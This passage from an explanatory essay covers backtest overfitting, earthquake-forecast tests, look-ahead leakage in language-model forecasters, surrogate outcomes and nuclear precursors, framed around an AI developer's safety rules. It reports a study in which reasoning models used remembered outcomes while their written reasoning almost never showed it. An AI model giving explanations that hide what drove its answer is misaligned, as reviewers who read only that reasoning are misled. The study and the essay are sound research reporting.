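The winner ranks below the median in four of the six splits, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 67%. Rule 1 leads only because of a single year. Whenever the data used to choose the winner include that year, Rule 1 wins, then ranks last on the remaining data.

If past performance had no predictive value, the winner would fall below the median about half of the time. An estimate near 50% therefore means that the analyst might as well have picked a rule at random. The procedure gave 55% for the best rule on random prices, which had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The researchers then added a real monthly pattern to another random series. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the estimated probability of overfitting was only 13%, so the procedure separated the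 real effect from luck when the Sharpe ratio hardly could.

Bailey and colleagues consider 16 blocks reasonable in most cases, which gives 12,870 splits. These splits all reuse the same 16 blocks, but the paper's estimate of the error, less than one percentage point, treats them as independent. A longer record helps more. In one simulation, 99 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole record and one had a ratio of 2. The estimated probability of overfitting was 10% to 20% with 1,000 days of data, and at most 4% with 2,000.

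### What the procedure misses

The estimated probability of overfitting depends on which versions the analyst reports. Suppose she adds five absurd rules to the toy case that each lose $10 million a year. The winners that came fourth out of four now come fourth out of nine, which is above the median, so the estimate falls from 67% to zero. Leaving out versions she tried also distorts the ranking, and Bailey and colleagues warn that this makes overfitting look less likely than it is.

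They compare unreported trials to an old fraud. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and does the same with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and they can't learn from their letters about the other 10,230. Readers are in the same position when an honest analyst forgets to report her failed attempts.

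The procedure also cannot correct bad data. Look-ahead leakage can affect every block, so the same version may win on both halves. The procedure cannot test the versions under conditions that none of the blocks contains, such as a crash after 16 calm quarters. The estimate can also be misleadingly high. When all the versions are good and perform about equally well, the winner on one half will often rank low on the other, even though any of them would have worked well. Finally, an analyst who tries many versions until one gets a low estimate has overfitted the estimate as well.

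### Three disasters and thousands of rules

A daily trading strategy produces about 250 results a year, but a rule meant to warn of rare disasters may have only three disasters in its whole record, and many rules will fit all three.

Suppose an economist has 40 years of data containing three financial crises. A warning rule that fires at random in 10% of years has a one in 1,000 chance of firing in all three crisis years. The economist tries every pair of 20 indicators, such as credit growth and house prices, with five possible thresholds for each indicator, which makes 190 × 25, or 4,750 rules. Even if the indicators have nothing to do with crises, she should expect about five of these rules to fire in all three crisis years. If there had been six crises, the chance for each rule would be one in a million, and she would probably find no worthless rule that fired in all six.

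Splitting the record into four blocks doesn't solve her problem. There are only three crises, so one half of the blocks always contains at most one, however she divides them. A rule's rank on that half depends on a single crisis or, if there is none, only on the rule's false alarms. Her count of 4,750 is probably also too low, because other economists have studied the same crises, and she may have picked her indicators because they worked in those studies. An AI developer that adjusts its safeguards to fit the few publicised incidents risks overfitting in the same way.

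### Freezing the forecasts first

The main remedy is to publicly register the rule and the scoring method, then run a forward test. Bailey and colleagues single out two finance researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results six months later. Nobody could have tuned that strategy to those six months. But six months is so short that a useless strategy has about a 24% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1.

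Seismologists have run longer tests. *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) describes RELM as the first competitive evaluation of forecasts of future earthquakes. The organisers fixed the data source, the processing methods and the proposed scores in advance. They divided a region covering California into 7,682 cells, each 0.1 degrees across. Every forecast had to give the expected number of earthquakes in each cell for each magnitude step, starting at 4.95 (Turcotte, Holliday and Rundle, *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*).

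The test ran from 1 January 2006 to 1 January 2011 with 17 forecasts, and 31 qualifying earthquakes occurred. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, found that a fairly simple model by Helmstetter and colleagues gave the best forecast, whether or not the scoring included aftershocks. The model assumes that larger earthquakes will occur where small ones, of magnitude 2 and above, have occurred since 1981.

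Even in a forward test, the best of 17 forecasts may also have been lucky. But the number of competitors was public, and the models could be tested again on later earthquakes. Bayona, Savran and colleagues did this in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (2022) for 2011 to 2020, when 40 more qualifying earthquakes occurred. None of the other models they tested did significantly better than the earlier winner, so its lead was probably not just luck.

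Other conclusions from the first five years did not last. Nearly all the original models had comfortably passed a test of whether earthquakes occurred where predicted, but most, including the winner, failed it in the following decade. The period was also unusually quiet, with 40 qualifying earthquakes compared with 83 in the 1990s, and most models predicted too many. The tests also provide little evidence about the most feared earthquakes, because only one of the 40 reached magnitude 7. Bayona and colleagues suggest that models based on known faults may do relatively better once large earthquakes occur there.

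### Tuned to 31 earthquakes

The same study reports how models tuned to a handful of earthquakes performed. After the first five years, a team led by David Rhoades made hybrids of the winning model and its rivals. Each hybrid multiplies the winner's forecast for a cell by a factor that depends on the rival's forecast for that cell. The team chose the factors to fit the earthquakes from those five years, 31 in the whole region and 22 in southern California.

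The score for comparing models is the *information gain per earthquake*. When two models expect the same total number of earthquakes, it is the average, over the earthquakes that occurred, of the natural logarithm of one model's forecast rate divided by the other's. A gain of 0.5 means that the model's rate was typically 1.65 times as high as the baseline's in the places where earthquakes happened. The baseline here is the original winner:

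| Model added to the winner | Gain in hindsight, 2006–2010 | Gain in the forward test, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of tectonic plates and faults | about 0.25 | −0.42 |
| Places with strongly fluctuating activity | about 0.25 | −0.71 |
| Measured strain in the ground (southern California) | about 0.5 | −0.68 |

A gain of −0.68 means the hybrid's rate was typically about half the baseline's where earthquakes occurred. Some of the 16 hybrids had been significantly better than the baseline in hindsight, but none was in the forward test.

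Rhoades's team had reduced each hybrid's score to allow for the number of settings fitted, which is a standard precaution. It also submitted all 16 hybrids for testing, so unreported failures don't explain the reversal. Bayona and colleagues think the main cause may be that the best settings were unstable because they were fitted to so few earthquakes. They also give other possible causes, including the lack of large earthquakes on known faults and a decline in the rival models' own accuracy. The forward test also had little data. In southern California it included only 13 to 16 earthquakes, depending on the area a model covered, while the hybrids forecast 44.

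A global model also combines past earthquakes with measurements of ground strain, but its makers fitted it to 1,085 earthquakes. Bayona and colleagues report that it was still outperforming its components after 651 later earthquakes. The two models differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the view that hybrids can work when they are fitted to enough events.

### The price of waiting

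RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), has since gathered many more outcomes by testing daily forecasts and counting smaller earthquakes. The latest large evaluation, the preprint *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, covers 27 models that produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018, when 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above occurred. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations, and 95% with their magnitudes. Newer models, and models calibrated on smaller earthquakes, did best.

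The larger count depends on the lower threshold. In the preprint's *Supplementary material*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues also compare models at the old threshold of 4.95. Two test periods had 131 and 38 earthquakes at the lower threshold, but only 7 and 6 at 4.95. Running a test for a decade also brings practical problems. Processing failures permanently destroyed some forecasts, and the organisers had to retire one model because of a software licence.

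RELM collected about six qualifying earthquakes a year. If the AI developer froze its new rules today and the safety team is right about them, the developer would see about one severe incident a year. Collecting 31 incidents would take about 31 years, plus the 18 months that a typical incident takes to be discovered.

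## Can a language model be back-tested on events it has read about?

A forward test would take the AI developer 31 years, and a back-test on past deployments would avoid that wait. Suppose the new rules include a language model that reads each proposal and estimates the probability of a severe incident. If the developer runs the model on proposals from 2024, and its training text includes news reports of the incidents that followed, the model may score well only because it was trained on those reports.

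An evaluator can prevent look-ahead leakage in an ordinary rule by withholding later information, but she can't withhold what a language model has already learned in training. Leakage can occur even if the training text never mentions the outcome. For example, a model trained on reports of layoffs and bank failures from late 2023 has an unfair advantage when asked to "forecast", as of early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession that year. Only outcomes after a model's *training cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends, should be new to it.

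### How later information gets in

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage can occur through the model's memory, its search tools and the choice of questions.

A model's memory can extend past its stated training cutoff. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that this was leakage, because press reports in October had already discussed a November meeting and the date may have been a guess. But developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the training data contain nothing later, so a model's release date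 is a safer limit.

Search tools can return later information even when the evaluator restricts them to earlier pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Websites often update pages without changing the date. Correctly dated results can also reveal later information, because search engines rank old pages with today's algorithm. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

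The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100 was a reasonable question. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an evaluator running a back-test in 2025 can include the question only if she has already died. A model that can tell when the test is taking place can therefore work out that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way. Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such set of four-option questions, a small 2021 model with no access to later information learned to pick the right answer up to 80% of the time. An evaluator can avoid the Queen Elizabeth problem by using only questions that would have been settled by the test date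 whatever the answer.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

The simplest way to try to stop a model from using remembered outcomes is to give it an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had been settled before the earliest of the nine training cutoffs, so every model could have read the answers. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so no model could have read the answers to those. If the instruction worked, the models should have scored about equally well on both sets.

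Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones, a gap of 0.13. The instruction worsened the models' scores on the old questions, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap. The remaining 52%, or about 0.07, is the measured difference between pretended and real ignorance. The study also gives 0.11 as the score *with* the instruction, which is inconsistent with its other figures. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars receive much more coverage.

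Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were worse at pretending. With the instruction, their gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models. When the researchers also asked for written reasoning, the gaps rose to 0.097 and 0.067. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written explanations mentioned nothing after the pretended date, so an evaluator who read only the explanations would have found almost nothing wrong.

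Part of the gap may arise because the events of 2025 are harder to predict from January 2023 than those of 2023. Even a model that pretended perfectly not to know what happened later would probably still show a gap. Li and colleagues showed that human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But those people made their forecasts in the first two weeks after each question opened, rather than in January 2023.

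A more convincing check compares two models on the same questions. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek's training text covers most or all of that period, while GPT-5.1's ends in September 2024. On later questions, which were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. A general difference in ability therefore does not explain DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions.

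### Training only on old text

A model trained only on text from before an event doesn't have to ignore the outcome. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model's training text included only web pages that a crawler had collected by its cutoff year. The researchers had a modern language model write the examples that taught these models to follow instructions. To stop it from adding later knowledge, they allowed it to use only words from a document of the right year, plus connecting words such as "and".

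They then measured how much leakage improves simulated stock trading. The models labelled 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and a simulated investor traded on the labels. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's headlines were labelled by the model trained on text up to the previous year, and 3.65 when the 2024 model labelled all the headlines. The 2024 model also scores slightly higher on general tests, which could explain part of the difference, but all the models had about the same amount of training text.

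These models are weak, however. They have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, the 2024 version scores 23.7%, which is no better than guessing. A dated model can therefore help to measure leakage, but it cannot show how well the much larger model in the developer's review would have done.

### Subtracting the memory

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and weakens the influence of remembered outcomes as it answers. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call their version FinCAD. A language model chooses each word by giving a score to every candidate. FinCAD runs the model once with the financial data for the decision and once without the data, using a prompt designed to bring out what it remembers about that stock and date. It then combines the two scores for each word:

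adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 when given the data, which means a 73% chance of "buy" if these are the only options. From memory alone, it scores them at 3 and 0. If α is 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the chance of "buy" falls to 50%. FinCAD sets α separately for each stock and date, with a higher value when the model's memory-based answer is unusually confident for that stock.

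In a simulation covering 2010 to 2020, the language model Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 by trading Nvidia shares. With FinCAD, it made $237,000. Across five large companies, FinCAD reduced the final value by an average of 45%. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, FinCAD barely changed the results.

These figures do not prove that FinCAD removed only leakage, since making decisions worse would also reduce profits. The 2025 results are weak reassurance, because α was close to zero that year and FinCAD was mostly switched off. Better evidence comes from ranking eleven models by their results for 2010 to 2020 and again for 2025. FinCAD raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.78 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order. Hiding the company names lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction not to look ahead lowered it to 0.48. However, FinCAD's improvement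 disappears without Qwen2.5-14B, and 2025 is only one year. The method also needs the model's internal word scores, which some commercial services do not provide.

### Checking the date of every claim

Some methods check the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, propose TimeSPEC, which has the model search for earlier evidence and draft a forecast. TimeSPEC then splits the explanation into single claims and checks when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft. The final forecast may use only the claims that passed.

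To measure leakage, the researchers weight each claim by its influence, which they estimate from how the forecast changes when the model sees different subsets of the claims. The leaked share is the proportion of the total influence that comes from claims that are too recent. They tested 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs and 827 settled afterwards. For the model Qwen3.5-35B, with accuracy measured as 100% minus the Brier score, the results were:

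| Method | Leaked share, old questions | Accuracy, old questions | Leaked share, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 80.5% | 0.6% |
| Instruction plus self-review | 1.6% | 79.9% | 0.5% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 85.4% | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 83.9% | 3.7% |

The last column shows that date filters are unreliable. The model could not have learned the outcomes of the new questions in training, but the leaked share was 16.7% with date-filtered search and 0.6% without search. TimeSPEC removed most of this leakage.

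However, TimeSPEC does not reliably remove leakage from memory, because the model that remembers the outcome also writes the final forecast, and TimeSPEC checks only the claims the model writes down. In their simulated-ignorance study, Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from leaked outcomes even when the written reasoning contains no leaked information.

TEMPO (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model itself to avoid evidence from after a past case's cutoff date. For each case, the model writes a group of answers and lists the evidence for each one with its date. If any answer uses late evidence, the training rewards every answer in the group only for avoiding it. An answer earns 1 if it has no late claims, 0.61 if it has one and 0.37 if it has two. Accuracy counts only when no answer in the group uses late evidence.

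On three tasks (ranking stocks, estimating athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions), TEMPO reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Performance improved by 6–13% on tasks where the earlier evidence was informative. This improvement is hard to interpret on its own, because the model may have learned to use the earlier evidence better, but it would also earn higher rewards if it had learned to use remembered outcomes without listing them.

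### Estimating the leakage

If an evaluator cannot remove the leakage, she might estimate it and correct the score. The usual check is whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so leakage should have been impossible. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's knowledge goes out of date after its cutoff, which gives it a legitimate advantage on earlier questions. This advantage, which Zhang and Stadie call *recency*, looks the same as leakage in the scores.

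Testing a model on more questions from before its cutoff cannot separate forecasting skill from leakage. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.10 on such questions. Without leakage, it might have scored 0.10 or much worse, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Even a faint memory of an event can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model without leakage would give a deployment a 2% chance of a severe incident, and the incident happens. Its Brier score is (0.02 − 1)², or 0.96. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 51%, the score falls by 75%, to 0.24. In general, if memory moves a forecast by a share *w* of the distance to the truth, the Brier score falls by a share *w*(2 − *w*).

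Rare events make this problem worse. If the model gives each of a year's 200 deployments a 2% chance of causing an incident and two do, its average score is 0.010. If partial recall of its training data led it to give those two a 50% chance instead, the score would improve to 0.003, and the model would appear to be good at predicting incidents.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate the leakage, both of which need information from outside the back-test. One, *regression discontinuity*, measures any sudden change in performance at the training cutoff. If a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions settled just before its cutoff and 0.20 on those settled just after, the estimated leakage is 0.05. This assumes that the evaluator knows the cutoff date, that the model had no access to later information, and that without leakage its performance would have changed smoothly. The model's knowledge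 goes out of date gradually, so this should not cause a jump. But the estimate applies only to questions near the cutoff, and it will be too low if the training data contain few reports from the final weeks.

The other method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the model with another whose training text contains none of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, where lower is better, and the comparison model scores 0.17 and 0.20 on the same questions. The scores worsened by 0.08 and 0.03, so the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.05, and the tested model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.17. This assumes that recency affects both models equally. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a weak, old comparison model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated leakage for one model rose to 0.055, but they found no significant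 leakage with a better-matched comparison model.

To check their methods for measuring leakage against a known answer, researchers trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The jump at the cutoff correctly showed which copy had seen the outcomes, but at 0.052 it was about twice the true average leakage of 0.024. It was too large partly because 83% of the stated outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on later questions as well and do worse on them.

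The results for leading models are mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with related models' forecasts made at the time and found a significant jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with two other companies' models gave a nonsignificant jump of 0.034. Five models that seemed to do better on older questions showed no significant leakage after adjustment, but the tests could easily have missed leakage smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. The AI developer would have even less data, because with two severe incidents a year it could expect only half an incident in the 90 days on each side of a cutoff.

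### Questions from after the cutoff

The safest approach is to use only questions settled after the model's cutoff, but there are few of them. Paleka and colleagues found that the time available was shrinking, because developers were releasing models sooner after their cutoffs and replacing them faster. Comparing several models fairly requires questions settled after the latest of their cutoffs, so each new model makes more of the old questions unusable.

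The questions may also depend on each other. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A model that assumed the right winner could beat one that gave honest probabilities, so an evaluator needs questions from several separate periods to tell skill from luck.

Slow outcomes are a further problem. A model with a December 2025 cutoff, tested in October 2026, can be tested on only about ten months of events after its cutoff. In the running example, incidents come to light after 18 months on average, so a typical incident from a deployment approved just after the cutoff would still be unknown. The developer could include older deployments whose incidents emerged after the cutoff, but the model's training text might include early signs of trouble that nobody had seen when those deployments were approved.

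Live benchmarks avoid leakage from training by collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known. The best-known is ForecastBench, which regularly collects models' forecasts of future events and archives them. From its public archive, Zhang and Stadie assembled 1,646 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, settled between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Each question has a baseline forecast that human participants made before the outcome. Later researchers can also use the archived model forecasts as a leak-free comparison, as in the GPT-5.5 test.

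A model with web access can match the human forecasters on these benchmarks by copying the current market probability, without any skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much a model improves on the market. The questions may also be unlike the decisions an organisation cares about. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates.

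The AI developer could build a similar archive by recording the model's forecast for each deployment on the day of the decision. Nobody could later improve those forecasts by trying different prompts, and no later training could contaminate them. But by the time a typical incident came to light, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

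## What can be judged before the outcomes arrive?

Suppose the AI developer adopts the new rules in January and reviews them at the end of December. Incidents come to light 18 months after release on average, so the reviewers will not yet know about most of the incidents the year's deployments will cause. A common assumption is that delays follow an *exponential distribution*, in which an undiscovered incident has the same chance of coming to light each month, however long it has stayed hidden. The share discovered within *t* years of release is then 1 − e^(−*t*/1.5).

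By the end of December, a January deployment has had nearly a year to reveal an incident, and a late December deployment has had a few days. If the developer spreads its deployments evenly over the year, the average share visible at the year's end is:

1 − 1.5 × (1 − e^(−1/1.5)) = 27%

Under the old rules, the developer would expect a year's deployments to cause two incidents, but only 0.54 of them would be reported by the end of that year. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.54), or 58%. Under the new rules, if the safety team is right, it is 76%. A first year with no reported incidents is therefore only 1.3 times as probable if the new rules work as if they don't, compared with 2.7 times once every report is in. The share of incidents reported rises slowly, from 27% at the end of the first year to 63% after one more year, 81% after two and 90% after three.

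### Counting cases that are still open

Dividing the visible incidents by all 200 deployments would treat every open case as safe. *Survival analysis* avoids this by counting each case only for the time somebody has watched it. Doctors use it in studies where some patients are still alive at the end.

Suppose a hospital has fitted 1,000 artificial hips and watched all of them for a year, during which 20 failed. It has watched 500 of them for a second year, which 490 began in working order and 15 failed during. Dividing the 35 failures by 1,000 hips gives 3.5%, which understates the two-year failure rate because half of the hips have not yet had a second year in which to fail. The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this by multiplying the chance of surviving the first year by the chance that a hip still working then survives the second. This gives 0.98 × 475/490, or 95%, so the estimated two-year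 failure rate is 5%.

The AI developer can make a similar correction by weighting each deployment by the share of incidents that should have surfaced by its age. At the end of the first year, its 200 deployments count as 54 fully observed ones. If one incident has surfaced, the estimated rate is 1/54, or 1.9%, rather than the 0.5% given by dividing by 200. If none has, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5.5%, compared with 1.5% if all 200 had been fully observed.

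The correction assumes that newer cases behave as older ones did at the same age, and that evaluators do not stop tracking cases for reasons related to the outcome. If the developer withdraws models that show problems early and stops looking for harm they have already done, its remaining cases will look too safe.

Finally, the developer must know how long incidents take to surface under the new rules. The first year is too short to establish this, because no deployment under those rules is more than a year old. Suppose the new rules do not reduce the number of incidents but replace crude failures with subtle ones, so that the average delay doubles to three years. Only 15% of incidents would then be visible at the end of the year, and the developer would expect to see 0.30 incidents, compared with 0.54 under the old rules. If the developer corrected for the old delays, it would estimate a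 45% reduction, close to what the safety team promised.

### Surrogate outcomes

The developer might use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as tumour size does for survival. Suppose minor incidents affect 20% of deployments and surface within weeks. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the developer could detect a halving of that rate with about 200 deployments under each set of rules, which would take one year under each. But it would still need a reason to think that severe incidents had fallen too.

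In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice required that a test for an effect on a surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome, as Kallus and Mao (2020) explain in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*. His criterion is that among people with the same value of the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

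A surrogate such as tumour shrinkage fails most obviously when the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, for example by damaging the heart. Even without another route, a surrogate can fail if some unmeasured factor influences both it and the outcome. Suppose tumours shrink more easily in young patients, who also live longer. Among patients whose tumours have shrunk, the untreated will mostly be young, while the treated will include older patients whose tumours shrank only because of the drug. The treated patients in this group will therefore die sooner on average, even though the drug did them no harm.

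A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received the treatment and the early measurements, but not the final outcome. The other is an older set of records that contains the early measurements and the final outcome, but need not show who was treated. The analyst uses the older records to estimate the *surrogate index*:

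μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

The index is the average final outcome *Y* among people with early measurements *s* and background characteristics *x*. The analyst calculates it for everyone in the experiment. If treatment was assigned at random, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

Suppose a job-training programme raises the share of people in work after 18 months from 30% to 40%. In older records, people who had a job at 18 months worked 60% of the time over the following years, and those without one worked 20%. The index predicts that the programme will raise the share of time worked over those years by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20), or four percentage points.

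The prediction needs three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the experiment has no unobserved confounding, which random treatment ensures.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's criterion holds for the early measurements taken together.
- *Comparability*: the early measurements predict the final outcome equally well in the older records and in the experiment.

If the programme pushes people into jobs that do not last, surrogacy fails. Suppose its graduates who have a job at 18 months later work only 50% of the time. The treated group then averages 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%, the same as the untreated group's 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%. The programme has no long-term effect, although the index predicted a gain of four points. Athey and colleagues prove that no one can detect this mistake from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

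### A test on job training

To test the method, Athey and colleagues applied it to an experiment whose long-term result was already known. In the late 1980s, California randomly assigned some welfare recipients to GAIN, a programme that helped them find work. Researchers followed both groups for 36 quarters, or nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were not, and the programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

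Athey and colleagues then hid Riverside's later results. They built the index from 13,725 people in three other places, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in the early quarters. They compared it with simply averaging the effect on employment seen so far:

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index | Actual nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 6.4 points |
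| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The simple average was far too high after 18 months because the programme's effect later faded. The index allows for fading because it uses older records, which show how often early jobs led to later ones. After the same 18 months, it was close to the estimate that otherwise took nine years to obtain.

Athey and colleagues could tell that three quarters were too few and six were enough because they had the hidden data. An official running a live programme could not have known this. The hidden data also let them check the assumptions directly. With six quarters, surrogacy passed but comparability failed, since people in Riverside averaged about one percentage point less employment over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record and background. The error did little damage here, but the method depends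 heavily on its assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. Medical statisticians already judge surrogates similarly, by checking across many completed trials whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends that approach to surrogate indices. An AI developer can't do the same because it has no set of past rule changes with known effects on severe incidents.

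### The drugs that suppressed the warning sign

In a well-known medical case, a plausible surrogate pointed the wrong way. Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, called ventricular premature beats, after a heart attack, and they are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them would also reduce the risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm (Pratt and Moye, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*).

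The trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and randomised only those who responded, so the drugs were known to improve the surrogate in the patients being compared. In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying.

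NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points, so chance is a very poor explanation. The organisers stopped a third drug, moricizine, in August 1991, also because of excess deaths.

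Measuring more surrogates would probably not have helped. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that the groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, angina or other non-lethal events, and that the cause of the extra deaths was unknown. An index built from those events would not have shown the harm. Only a count of deaths did, and that was possible because enough patients died within two years.

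Few surrogates fail this badly, but many remain unconfirmed. American regulators can approve a cancer drug early because it shrinks tumours or delays their growth, on condition that the company later tests whether it helps patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 such approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, regulators had converted 29 to full approval, and 20 of the 46 (43%) had a later trial showing that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The other 26 drugs had not necessarily failed, since seven cases were still open and some of the later trials measured only another surrogate, such as the time until the cancer grew.

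### Near misses at nuclear plants

A surrogate is useful only if it happens more often or sooner than the outcome. For nuclear accidents, engineers look at *precursors*, events that could have led to an accident if more had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main purpose is to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants rather than the risk from any one plant.

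The programme gives each event a probability of core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two versions of this measure. One is the conditional probability of core damage given what happened. The other is the increase in the probability of core damage, which suits a fault that went undiscovered for a time.

An analyst calculates the conditional probability of core damage by entering the actual failures into a risk model of the plant and working out the chance that everything else that could have prevented the damage would also have failed. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid and one of its two emergency generators does not start. The other starts, and the core is not damaged. If, in the model, the second generator has a 2% chance of failing and the staff have a 10% chance of failing to restore power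 in time by other means, the conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%.

For a hidden fault, the analyst multiplies the increase in yearly risk by the time the fault lasted. Suppose a faulty valve raises the chance of core damage from one in 100,000 a year to five in 100,000, and the fault lasts 30 days. The added risk is 0.00004 × 30/365, or about three in a million. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2025) gives the same score to a real fault at the South Texas Project, where a pressure relief valve failed to open in October 2024 when staff operated its switch in the control room.

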